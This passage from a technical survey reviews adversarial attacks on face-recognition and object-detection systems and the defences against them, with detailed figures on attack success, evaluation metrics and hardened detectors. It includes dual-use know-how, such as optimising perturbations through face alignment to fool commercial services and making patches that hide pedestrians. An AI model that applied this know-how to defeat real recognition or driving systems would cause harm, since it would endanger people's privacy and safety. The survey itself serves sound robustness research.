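The last two columns give the false-accept rates at the shared thresholds, which suit aligned faces fairly well but are too low for whole photographs. A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder and impersonation look easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold for two published impersonation methods, AMT-GAN's success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. They ran the released code themselves and could not fully explain why their success rates for DiffAM were so much lower than the 75.79% reported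 in the DiffAM paper.

With correct thresholds, alignment did not weaken either impersonation method. The change in AMT-GAN's success rate was too small to distinguish from zero, and DiffAM's rose by 8.1 points. The evidence that testing on whole photographs exaggerates an attack's strength therefore applies only to dodging.

The exaggeration also depends on which front end the attacker optimised for. TIP-IM, which optimises on the aligned face, succeeded on 17.8% of whole photographs and 42.9% of aligned faces. Testing on whole photographs understated its success rate and made it look far worse than three other attacks in the comparison.

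### Optimising through alignment

The remedy is to include alignment in the optimisation, as LowKey did in 2021. Parlayıcı and colleagues compute the gradient through the rotation, scaling and cropping, but not through the detector. To allow for differences between detectors, they move the landmarks by a random amount at each step, typically 1.5 pixels. Half the steps use the aligned face, and the other half use the whole photograph.

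On aligned faces, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, and the budget-allocating attack's rose from 86.0% to 98.2%. Random rescaling without alignment produced about half of the budget-allocating attack's gain. On the three newer matchers, the average success rate rose from 1.9% to 47.3% for MI-FGSM and from 35.1% to 83.9% for the budget-allocating attack.

Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested about 100 photographs on two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition. The first two columns show the results on a research matcher that the attacks hadn't used as a surrogate.

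| Attack | Research matcher, whole | Research matcher, aligned | Face++ | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72% | 13% | 13.1% | 8% |
| MI-FGSM through alignment | 76% | 65% | 56.6% | 54% |
| Budget-allocating | 100% | 72% | 61.6% | 18% |
| Budget-allocating through alignment | 99% | 99% | 88.9% | 74% |

The aligned test predicts the results on Face++ fairly well, but overestimates all four results on Amazon. The Amazon figures depend heavily on the threshold. They are based on a threshold of 80 out of 100, the value Amazon documents for a match, but none of the 300 pairs of different people scored above 10. With a threshold of 10, optimising through alignment raised MI-FGSM's success only from 0% to 9%, and the budget-allocating attack's from 7% to 21%.

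LowKey kept the right person out of Amazon's top 50 matches in 97.6% of searches. Differences between the tests may explain why this looks much better than any of the results above. Cherepanova and colleagues searched a large database with different photographs of each person, while Parlayıcı and colleagues compared each altered photograph with its own original. Amazon may also have changed its software in the five years between the tests.

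### Where the two front-end studies differ

Croft and colleagues found that the resizing method hardly matters, while Parlayıcı and colleagues found that resampling matters most. These results are compatible because Croft and colleagues changed how the software blends neighbouring pixels but kept the crop and scale the same, whereas alignment changes which part of the photograph the matcher receives and at what scale.

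The two studies also found different effects when the perturbation moves the detector's output. Croft and colleagues used the box from the unaltered photograph in their main experiments. When they ran MTCNN again on the altered photographs, the new boxes had an IoU of 0.93 to 0.94 with the old ones, and LowKey's average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30, which means the attack was weaker. In the step-by-step table above, by contrast, landmarks from the altered photograph made the attacks slightly stronger. Parlayıcı and colleagues explain that Croft and colleagues had optimised their perturbations for the exact crop, so moving the crop weakened the attack. Perturbations made for the whole photograph don't depend on a particular crop, so the poorer alignment only makes matching harder.

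The biggest difference concerns the choice of detector. In the tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, replacing MTCNN with RetinaFace changed MI-FGSM's success only from 24.4% to 25.2%. They argue that alignment removes most of the differences between detectors, since it moves every face to the same template. This is plausible, but their comparison is weak evidence for it, because MTCNN and RetinaFace also gave nearly the same results without alignment in Croft and colleagues' table. A better test would align faces with landmarks from dlib, whose crops caused much more trouble.

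## How attack success is counted

Readers often cannot compare success rates from two papers on detectors, even when both test the same attack. Chow and colleagues reported that ten steps of their TOG attack cut YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 54.16% to 3.52%, a drop of 93.5%. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack for another software library and also ran ten steps on YOLOv3 and COCO, but with different trained weights and a slightly looser limit on pixel changes. They found that mAP dropped by only about 60%. Papers that also use different measures are even harder to compare.

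### What average precision misses

Yang, Wei and colleagues, who designed the universal patches for hiding faces, argue that average precision (AP) is the wrong measure for such attacks because it depends only on how the detector's boxes rank by score.

| Case | Face scores | Highest false score | AP | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.998, 0.997, 0.996, 0.995 | 0.60 | 1 | 100% |
| Attack lowers all four scores | 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.60 | 1 | 0% |
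| Attack adds one false face | 0.998, 0.997, 0.996, 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.68 | 100% |

In the second row, the detector reports no faces, but AP stays at 1 because the faces still rank above all the background boxes. In the third row, it finds every real face, but the precision values at the four faces are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, so AP, their average, is 0.68. Many benchmarks interpolate by replacing each precision with the highest one at the same or greater recall, which changes all four values to 4/5 and raises AP to 0.80.

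False boxes that rank below the last correct detection don't change AP, however many there are. This may be why TOG's fabrication attack lowered YOLOv3's mAP by only 27% in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

The second row is an extreme case. AP pools the boxes from all test images, so a face whose score drops to 0.5 usually ranks below some false alarms from other images. Some researchers also delete low-scoring boxes before computing AP, which would make AP 0 in that row. A fixed threshold can instead overstate an attack's effect, because lowering a score from 0.991 to 0.989 counts as a full success.

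As an alternative, Yang, Wei and colleagues combine precision P and recall R:

F_β = (1 + β²) / (β²/P + 1/R)

They plot the F-score against the score threshold and use the area under the curve, with a smaller area meaning a stronger attack. Their formula gives the β² weight to precision, whereas the usual one gives it to recall, so with β below 1 their version favours recall instead of precision. Their best patch leaves the detector with 98.2% precision and 20.6% recall at a threshold of 0.99. With β = 0.1, that gives 0.21 in their version and 0.95 in the usual one, so anyone who used a standard software function would conclude that the patch had hardly worked.

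The measure also favors patches that cause false faces, because false faces lower precision and therefore F_β. The paper doesn't discuss this flaw, even though it aims for patches that don't cause false faces. Its face-like Patch-IoU patch, with 2.7% precision and recall, has an F_β of 0.03 at that threshold, which makes it look like the better attack. The paper's other suggestion, comparing recall only where precision stays high, avoids this problem.

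### The score threshold

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much the threshold matters. They optimised a separate patch against each of six detectors and pasted it digitally on the person in each of 331 photographs. Three of the detectors are closed-set, with a fixed list of classes, and three are open-vocabulary, so the user types in what to look for. The table shows how often the patch hid the person, by a measure defined below.

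| Detector | Lowest threshold | Usual threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% | 23.1% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 3.6% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

The thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 for each of the three closed-set detectors at the top, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 for each of the open-vocabulary ones. The attack succeeds nine times as often on YOLO26s as on Grounding DINO Tiny at a threshold of 0.1, but almost equally often on both at their usual thresholds.

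Lowering a detector's threshold can make it harder to attack, but it also produces more false alarms. Liang and colleagues don't count these, because they check only whether some reported box fits the person. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on clean images, much as researchers do for face matchers.

They also tested five vision-language models, which answer a written prompt with the coordinates of a box and give no score. The success rate on these models depends on how the prompt is worded. When MiniCPM-V 4.6 was given the prompt used during optimisation, the patch succeeded on 9.2% of images, the lowest rate of all eleven models. With three other wordings, it succeeded on 19.7% to 42.7%.

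### Denominators and control patches

Suppose a test set contains 100 people. The detector finds 90 of them in the original images, 75 when a plain grey patch covers part of each person, and 30 when the patch is adversarial. Assume that the 30 are all among the 75, and that the 75 are all among the 90.

| What the researchers count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All people missed | 70 / 100 | 70% |
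| People lost, out of those found before the attack | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Extra misses compared with the grey patch | 70% − 25% | 45 points |
| People lost, out of those found with the grey patch | 45 / 75 | 60% |

The first figure includes ten people whom the detector missed even before the attack. Chow and colleagues use the second for vanishing attacks. For fabrication attacks, they define the success rate as the share of images in which the number of boxes rises. An image with one extra box therefore counts the same as an image with a thousand, and an image in which two false boxes replace two real ones doesn't count as a success.

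The last row is the conditional attack success rate that Liang and colleagues use:

cASR = (1/|G|) Σ fᵢ

The sum runs over G, the set of images in which the model detects the person despite a grey patch. fᵢ is 1 if no predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person once the adversarial patch replaces the grey one, and 0 otherwise. They prefer this to subtracting the grey patch's success rate from the attack's because, if the grey patch already hides 60% of people, even an attack that never fails would score only 40 percentage points.

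The face patches described earlier show why this helps. Relative to the noise patch, the best adversarial patch reduced recall by 62% both on the easy faces of WIDER FACE and on the whole validation set. In percentage points, the attack seems much weaker on the whole set, where it lowered recall by 17 points, compared with 53 on the easy faces. Recall on the whole set was 22.5% without a patch, 14.2% with a noise patch and 5.4% with the adversarial one.

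A drawback of the conditional rate is that it covers a different set of images for each model. The vision-language model InternVL3-2B found only 27.6% of the people in 999 street photographs without a patch. Its conditional rate of 35.4% covers 305 of those images, while other models' rates cover many more.

### When a badly placed box counts as a miss

If a person's true box is 60 by 180 pixels and the detector draws a 60 by 60 box around the head and shoulders, the IoU is 0.33, which usually counts as a miss. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that this detection would still give a car a reason to brake. They therefore propose a practical attack success rate (PASR), which treats a person as hidden only if no reported box touches them. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

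This can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The table compares T-SEA with Cao and colleagues' attack. Both sets of patches were optimised on YOLOv3, and the results are averages over seven other detectors on COCO.

| Attack | mAP | People missed at IoU 0.5 | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 47.77% | 47.02% | 38.88% |
| Cao and colleagues | 24.27% | 55.38% | 31.62% |

The newer attack is stronger when measured by mAP or the share of people missed, but weaker when measured by PASR, presumably because it more often leaves a fragment of a box on the person.

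PASR uses a strict criterion for hiding a person, but counts an attack on an image as successful if it hides at least one person. If an attack hides each person with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it succeeds on 10% of images with one person and on 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of images with five. Crowded test sets can therefore inflate PASR. Random patches already reach 16% to 23%, depending on the detector. On YOLOv4, the older AdvPatch attack scores 19.5% and a random patch 18.2%, so AdvPatch itself has almost no effect.

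Liang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of misplaced boxes. They divide failures into omission (no box), substitution (a box on the patch) and displacement (a box that fits neither the person nor the patch), and argue that omission is the least dangerous because later software can detect it. That seems doubtful, since an empty road also produces no box. Their concern about substitution is more convincing. If the detector reports only a 30-pixel-high patch on the 180-pixel person, the person counts as detected under PASR, but software that estimates distance from a person's height in the image would place them at six times their true distance.

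A single success rate does not distinguish omissions from misplaced boxes. The patch for Grounding DINO Tiny succeeded on 63.6% of the ordinary test images and 62.1% of the street photographs, but omissions fell from 49.4% to 8.8% while misplaced boxes rose correspondingly. Neither team connected its detectors to a system that plans a car's movements, so their disagreement about which errors are dangerous remains unresolved.

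### Comparing attacks under common settings

Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison because papers define success too differently. They instead measured the percentage drop in mAP, using the same trained detectors for every attack, ten steps, and pixel changes of up to 10 out of 255 for non-patch attacks.

Common settings can favor some attacks over others, though. DPatch, a patch attack, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6.4% when run for ten steps, but its designers had used thousands. Random noise at the same pixel limit lowered mAP by almost as much, 5.9%. Results also depend on the mix of object sizes. An attack made on two other detectors lowered the AP of a larger Faster R-CNN by 27% on small objects and 13.5% on large ones.

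The noise control is most useful when an attack's effect is small. The same transferred attack lowered the mAP of Grounding DINO with its larger backbone by 4.1%, but noise alone lowered it by 2.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that robustness to white-box attacks and robustness to transferred attacks are unrelated. They used EBAD, an attack designed for ensembles, to attack each of seven detectors directly and by transfer from each of the others. YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost the most mAP to the white-box attack (43.4%) but the least to transferred attacks (4.4% on average). The correlation between the two losses is −0.23, although seven detectors are too few to rule out a relationship.

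The white-box figures are also doubtful. DETR lost 8.0% to the direct attack and 8.8% to perturbations made on RetinaNet, so the direct attack was far from the worst case. In the tests by Nazeri and colleagues described earlier, ten steps of PGD with the same pixel limit removed more than 80% of a small DETR's AP.

### Frames and encounters

For video, many researchers report the share of frames in which the detector misses the object. That share doesn't predict the effect on a tracker, which can bridge scattered misses but may lose the object after many misses in a row.

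Cao and colleagues measured the longest run of consecutive frames in which a detector missed a pedestrian. They attached an A4 print of a patch to the pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car approaching at about 7 kilometres per hour. The longest run was 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, with their own patch, and 5, 9 and 12 frames with three older patches. The detector was YOLOv4-tiny, a small model, and the pedestrian stood still facing the camera.

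Even 69 consecutive missed frames may not be enough to defeat a tracker. The run ended when the car reached the pedestrian. A tracker that had already picked up the pedestrian and kept lost objects for 60 frames would have dropped the pedestrian only for the last nine frames, when the car was about 0.6 metres away. A run of misses is therefore hard to interpret without the distance at which it happened.

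### Whether the car runs the stop sign

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop sign detection make a car break a traffic rule. They tested five combinations of attack and detector, using three attacks and four detectors. The attacks were the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, SIB and FTE. The last two are among the hiding attacks that researchers later tried on real cars.

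They printed the altered signs, put them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. For each of nine distance ranges, they used at least 400 frames to calculate how often the detector found the sign. They then ran a driving simulator in which software randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. The rest of the system was complete and included a Kalman filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and controls for speed and steering. The simulated car drove ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour for each combination.

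The attacks' success rates on the detectors ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the car stopped at the line in all 150 runs. Because each combination had only 30 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level.

The sign detection rates for YOLOv2, the detector with the 71.2% success rate, help explain the result.

| Distance | Ordinary sign found | Altered sign found |
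|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The success rate of 71.2% is the average miss rate over the nine ranges, four of which lie beyond 25 metres. By the same calculation, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time. The attack therefore added less than 5 percentage points, nearly all of them within 10 metres of the sign.

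The system must detect the sign before the car reaches its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. At 30 miles per hour and 30 frames per second, a car covers those 5 metres in about 11 frames, so the detector would find the sign in about ten of them. In every run, the tracker had registered the sign in time.

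The simulation may make the attacks look too weak, because it deleted detections independently in each frame. Real misses tend to cluster, for example when glare hides a sign for a second, and a cluster is more likely to defeat a tracker. The reproduced attacks may also have been weaker than the originals, since none of the originals had public code. The SIB sign made for Faster R-CNN worked only between 40 and 45 metres, which suggests it didn't transfer to Wang and colleagues' version of the detector.

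Stop sign attacks can cause violations if they account for how a car approaches the sign. Wang and colleagues attribute the older attacks' failure to two oversights. The attackers optimised with sign sizes that didn't match what a camera sees on a real approach, and they ignored when the car has to start braking. Correcting both raised the violation rate by around 70%, which must mean percentage points because the earlier rate was zero.

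### What a report has to state

To make a success rate usable, a report needs to give:

- the detector's exact weights, input size and score threshold, with its recall and false alarms on clean images at that threshold
- the IoU a box needs to count as a detection, and whether a wrong label counts as a miss
- what the rate is a share of: all objects, objects found before the attack, images, frames or encounters
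- the result with an unoptimised patch or noise of the same size
- the attacker's access to the model, the number of steps, and the pixel limit or patch size
- for video, the number of separate approaches, the miss rate at each distance, and where the longest run of misses occurred
- for any claim about a car or another complete system, what that system did

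## Hardened detectors: controlled comparisons and mathematical guarantees

Attacking a detector gives only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. For a few hardened designs, researchers can also prove a lower bound that holds for every attack within a stated limit. An experiment is convincing only if the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the attack against it.

### Adversarial training and its two losses

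Adversarial training attacks the detector while it learns. It solves

min over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each step of adversarial training, the software attacks a batch of training images and then updates the weights θ to reduce the detector's errors on the attacked images. The hardened detector has no extra component, so an ordinary white-box attack on its new weights is already adapted to the defense.

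A detector's loss is the sum of a class loss and a box loss. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that the two losses' image gradients differ in size and often in direction. Suppose that for one pixel the class gradient is +0.6 and the box gradient is −0.9. Their sum is −0.3, so an attack step that increases the total loss lowers the pixel value. This raises the box loss but lowers the class loss, which partly undoes the attack on the label.

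Zhang and Wang make two attacked copies of each training image, one with an FGSM step on the class loss and one with an FGSM step on the box loss. They train on whichever copy has the higher total loss. The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC for an SSD detector, with pixel values changed by up to 8 out of 255.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
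| None | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Total loss | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Class loss only | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| Box loss only | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 17.2% |
| The better of the two | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

Choosing between the two copies beat training on the total loss in every test. Its advantage over training on the class loss alone was clear only under the class attack. It also reduced clean mAP by a third.

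### A stronger test of the same defences

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, repeated such tests with a better attack. Earlier papers had used PGD with a step size of 8, the most that a pixel value was allowed to change. Li, Chen and Hu instead took 20 steps of size 2. They compared several defences on SSD, again on PASCAL VOC.

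| Training method | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Adversarial, total loss | 54.8% | 20.7% | 37.7% |
| Zhang and Wang | 55.3% | 19.6% | 38.1% |
| Class-aware | 54.2% | 21.0% | 38.5% |
| RobustDet | 75.4% | 0.7% | 3.9% |

Zhang and Wang's rule lost its advantage. The class-aware method from *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021), which balances the loss across classes, also made no real difference.

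*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) introduced RobustDet, which adds a small network that judges whether an image is adversarial and adjusts the detector's convolutions accordingly. The paper reported 41.5% under the class attack. Li, Chen and Hu used the released code and weights, kept the limit of 8 and changed only the step size, and the result fell to 0.7%. The added network recognised large steps but missed a series of small ones.

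### Starting from a robust backbone

All these methods started from a backbone trained only on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu used an ImageNet classifier that other researchers had already trained adversarially. They then trained the whole detector adversarially, with the backbone's learning rate set to one tenth of the usual value. To save time, they computed the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, so training took about as long as standard training.

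The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN under the same attacks.

| Backbone and its learning rate | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard training | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, full rate | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% |
| Robust, full rate | 54.2% | 21.2% | 40.4% |
| Robust, frozen | 64.5% | 30.0% | 49.9% |
| Robust, one tenth | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

The frozen backbone already gives 30.0% under the class attack, so most of the robustness comes from ImageNet. Training at the full rate destroys nearly all of the benefit. This makes sense given the amount of data, since the detector learns from about 16,500 images and the classifier learned from 1.2 million. (The full-rate run with the robust backbone used a different optimiser from the one with the ordinary backbone. With the original optimiser, the robust backbone reached 29.0% even at the full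 rate.)

In tests on COCO with perturbations limited to 4/255, the choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of detector. Under the class attack, three very different detectors with robust ResNet-50 backbones scored between 25.2% and 27.7%. Switching all three to ConvNeXt-T, a more robust backbone, raised their scores to between 31.7% and 32.4%.

### Training against patches and clothing

Small changes to every pixel are a poor model of a printed patch, so *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors against both these changes and larger ones confined to part of an object. The training attack places a square at a random position in the object's box, divides it into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It may change pixels in those squares by up to 64 out of 255 and all other pixels by up to 4. The detector starts from a robust backbone.

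They optimised new attacks against each hardened Faster R-CNN. AdvPatch is Thys and colleagues' patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothes. The table shows AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attacks were digital, with the clothes rendered on a 3D model of a person, and were not limited to small pixel changes.

| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean renderings | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
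|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi (finds and removes patches) | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Robust backbone recipe | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The recipe in the third row helped against clothing even though its training used no patches, while Jedi did not help. Li, Zhu and colleagues state that adversarial training outperformed every other type of defence, but Jedi did better than the recipe against AdvPatch.

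Training on square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4% under AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the faint noise raised this to 72.8%. Selecting the squares by gradient then helped mainly against adversarial clothing, raising AP under AdvTexture from 24.9% to 63.3% (the figure in the main results is 60.2% for the same setting).

The gains vary between detectors. With FCOS, a single-stage detector, PBCAT reached 58.0% under AdvPatch, 28 points above the robust backbone recipe but only 4 above undefended FCOS. With a detection transformer, it reached 56.8% under AdvCaT but only 16.8% under AdvTexture.

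### Limiting how fast the output can change

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, limited the detector's sensitivity by design. A network g is L-Lipschitz if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a stack of layers, L is at most the product of the layers' own constants. A convolution's constant is the most by which it can stretch any input, so the software rescales and reshapes its weights to keep that at 1.

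If the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the attacker's budget is 3, one class score's lead over another can shrink by at most √2 × 3 ≈ 4.2. No attack within the budget can overturn a larger lead. LipSSD has no such guarantee, because one of its pooling layers has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the part that predicts box positions has no limit on its constant.

The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC under white-box attacks on each model. SLipSSD is a version with a looser limit.

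| Model | Budget | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6% | 16.6% | 33.2% | 37.4% | 52.0% |
| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1% | 7.4% | 16.4% | 19.5% | 40.0% |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 5 | 64.1% | 16.8% | 33.3% | 33.1% | 38.4% |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 5 | 61.2% | 13.2% | 31.9% | 34.7% | 53.7% |

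Adversarial training alone kept a higher clean mAP than LipSSD and did as well under the class and box attacks at a budget of 5 as LipSSD did at 3, but it had been trained on those attacks. Adding the Lipschitz limit to adversarial training slightly lowered performance under them and raised it by 15 points under mislabelling, which neither model had been trained on.

These budgets are small. A 300 by 300 colour image has 270,000 values, so a budget of 3 allows a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 out of 255. An attack that changes every value by 8 out of 255 would need a budget of 16.3.

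The loss of clean accuracy was much smaller on the KITTI driving images, where LipSSD scored 76.8% and SSD 79.8%. The class attack reduced LipSSD to 65.3% and SSD to 22.9%. The attack budget was only 1 on a much larger image, or about 0.14 out of 255 per pixel value.

### Little data: cars seen from above

Adversarial training needs many images, but a new camera site may have only a few hundred labelled ones. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) hardened a YOLOv3 car detector with 780 images of one street. They blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes and put patches of random noise on the cars. They added the original images back in the last phase of training because a detector trained only on black backgrounds reported many cars that weren't there.

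The attacker puts one optimised patch on the car's roof. The main measure is the detector's average confidence on the cars.

| Model | Clean | Patch made for the undefended model | Patch adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

AP hides this difference almost completely, at 95% for ordinary fine-tuning and 97% for ARMOR under the adapted patch.

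If the scores are roughly normal, the average of 0.62 and reported standard deviation of 0.20 imply that about a quarter of the cars fall below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. Wang, Lau and colleagues also tried variants of the adapted attack, and the strongest lowered the average to 0.48. The test set has only 63 images, all from the same street. With printed patches, ARMOR averaged 0.75 and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.38, but those patches were not adapted to either model.

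### A different detector for every frame

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the attacker from knowing which detector will run. For each frame, a second network turns random numbers into small changes to a YOLO detector's weights. The same random numbers determine how the software shuffles the pixels within 4 by 4 blocks, and each detector has learned to process images shuffled in its own way. AdROD runs ten such detectors and combines their boxes with those of the original one. When an object's score is low but varies a lot among the ten, AdROD treats this as a sign of attack and keeps the box.

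Wu and colleagues report attack success rates instead of mAP under attack. An attack succeeds in a frame if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly. With hardening, clean mAP fell only from 56.2% to 54.1%, while the success rate of SysAdv, a stop sign patch optimised for realistic sign sizes, fell from 72.8% to 19.5%.

A detector trained adversarially on stop sign patches did equally well against SysAdv, at 19.0%. However, a patch worn by a person succeeded 67.6% of the time against that detector and 17.2% of the time against AdROD.

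Wu and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers. This attacker optimised the patch on several detectors drawn from the same generator, and success rose to at most 25.7%. Using ten sampled detectors instead of two made the patch less effective, even against the undefended YOLO, where its success rate fell from 62% to 22%. This suggests that the optimisation had not converged, so an attacker who ran it for longer might do better.

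Running ten detectors takes 13 times as long as running one. A second mode, AdROD-II, starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, so it adds almost no running time until then.

### Checking two models against each other

Instead of resisting an attack, software can try to notice it. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object, on the same image. If the detector reports n objects, the segmentation model reports k, and m of them match in place and label, their consistency score is equivalent to

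C = 2m / (n + k)

The software flags an image if C is below a threshold. The test attacked 1,000 driving images using PGD with 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack cut one detector's mAP from 30.2% to 0.18%, and the best pair of models flagged nearly every attacked image.

Those attacks targeted one model at a time. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also tested an adapted attack that fools both models and pushes their raw predictions to agree. The table gives the average results for one pair.

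| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| On both models | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| On both, with agreement | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

The check still separates most attacked images from clean ones. A randomly chosen clean image has a higher score than a randomly chosen attacked one about 95% of the time. But in video at 30 frames per second, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 18 false alarms a minute.

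An attacker who wants to hide one pedestrian also has no reason to disrupt the whole scene. If both models agree on ten objects and the attack hides one from the detector alone, C is 18/19, or about 0.95, which is higher than the clean average. If the attack hides it from both, C is 1. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit report catching one physical patch attack on traffic signs, but their main experiments cover only attacks that disrupt the whole scene.

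### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee that works with any detector and needs no retraining. The guarantee builds on randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and combines the answers. For a classifier, the combined answer is the most common label. Box coordinates are numbers, so the obvious way to combine them would be to take the mean.

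The mean doesn't suit box coordinates, because a few extreme values can move it a long way. Suppose a box's left edge is at pixel 320 in every noisy copy of an image 640 pixels wide. If we know only that the mean is 320 and that values lie between 0 and 640, an attack as large as the noise level could move the mean to anywhere between 102 and 538. The median allows a much tighter bound.

Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each pixel value, and let q_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the noisy outputs fall. For any perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

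q_a(x) ≤ median(x + δ) ≤ q_b(x), with a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that the attack only shifts the centre of the noise, by at most ε/σ standard deviations. If ε = σ, b is 84.1%. On the clean image, 84.1% of outputs fall below q_b. A shift of one standard deviation can reduce that share to 50% at worst, so the median cannot rise above q_b. By the same argument, it cannot fall below the 15.9th percentile.

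In the example, both percentiles are 320, so the attack cannot move the median. If they were 312 and 331, the edge would stay between those values under attack. At ε = 2σ, the bounds widen to the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles.

A detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy copy of the image to the next, so the software must match boxes across copies before combining them. It could sort each list from left to right and take the median of all the first boxes, then of all the second boxes, and so on. But if the detector misses the first object in some copies, the second object moves up a place in those lists, and the coordinates of the two objects get mixed. Sorting within each class or region of the image limits this mixing. Poor matching makes the bounds wider, but they remain valid.

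Certified AP counts a detection as correct only if every box within the bounds would be correct. If each edge of a 100 by 100 pixel box can move by 10 pixels, the worst case is an 80 by 80 box inside it. The IoU is then 0.64, so the detection counts at a threshold of 0.5. If each edge can move by 20 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.36 and the detection doesn't count.

The guarantee covers only very small perturbations, because σ sets the noise added to each pixel value, while ε limits the total change across the image. When σ equals ε, the noise on a 300 by 300 image is about 520 times as strong as the perturbation. At that ratio, covering a change of 8 out of 255 in every value would require noise 16 times the full brightness range, and no detector could find anything in such an image. Printed patches also far exceed the limit.

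The method is also slow. Lébé and colleagues report that Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times for each smoothed result. The bounds hold with high probability rather than certainty, because the percentiles are estimated from a sample.

Lébé and colleagues also describe a 2025 runway detector with a guarantee against small changes to every pixel. It works on crops of 128 by 128 pixels, and they think such methods are not yet usable on large detectors.

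### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee against a patch that hides objects. It draws many lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on what remains, then does the same for the other side. It doesn't need to know the patch's shape, size or position.

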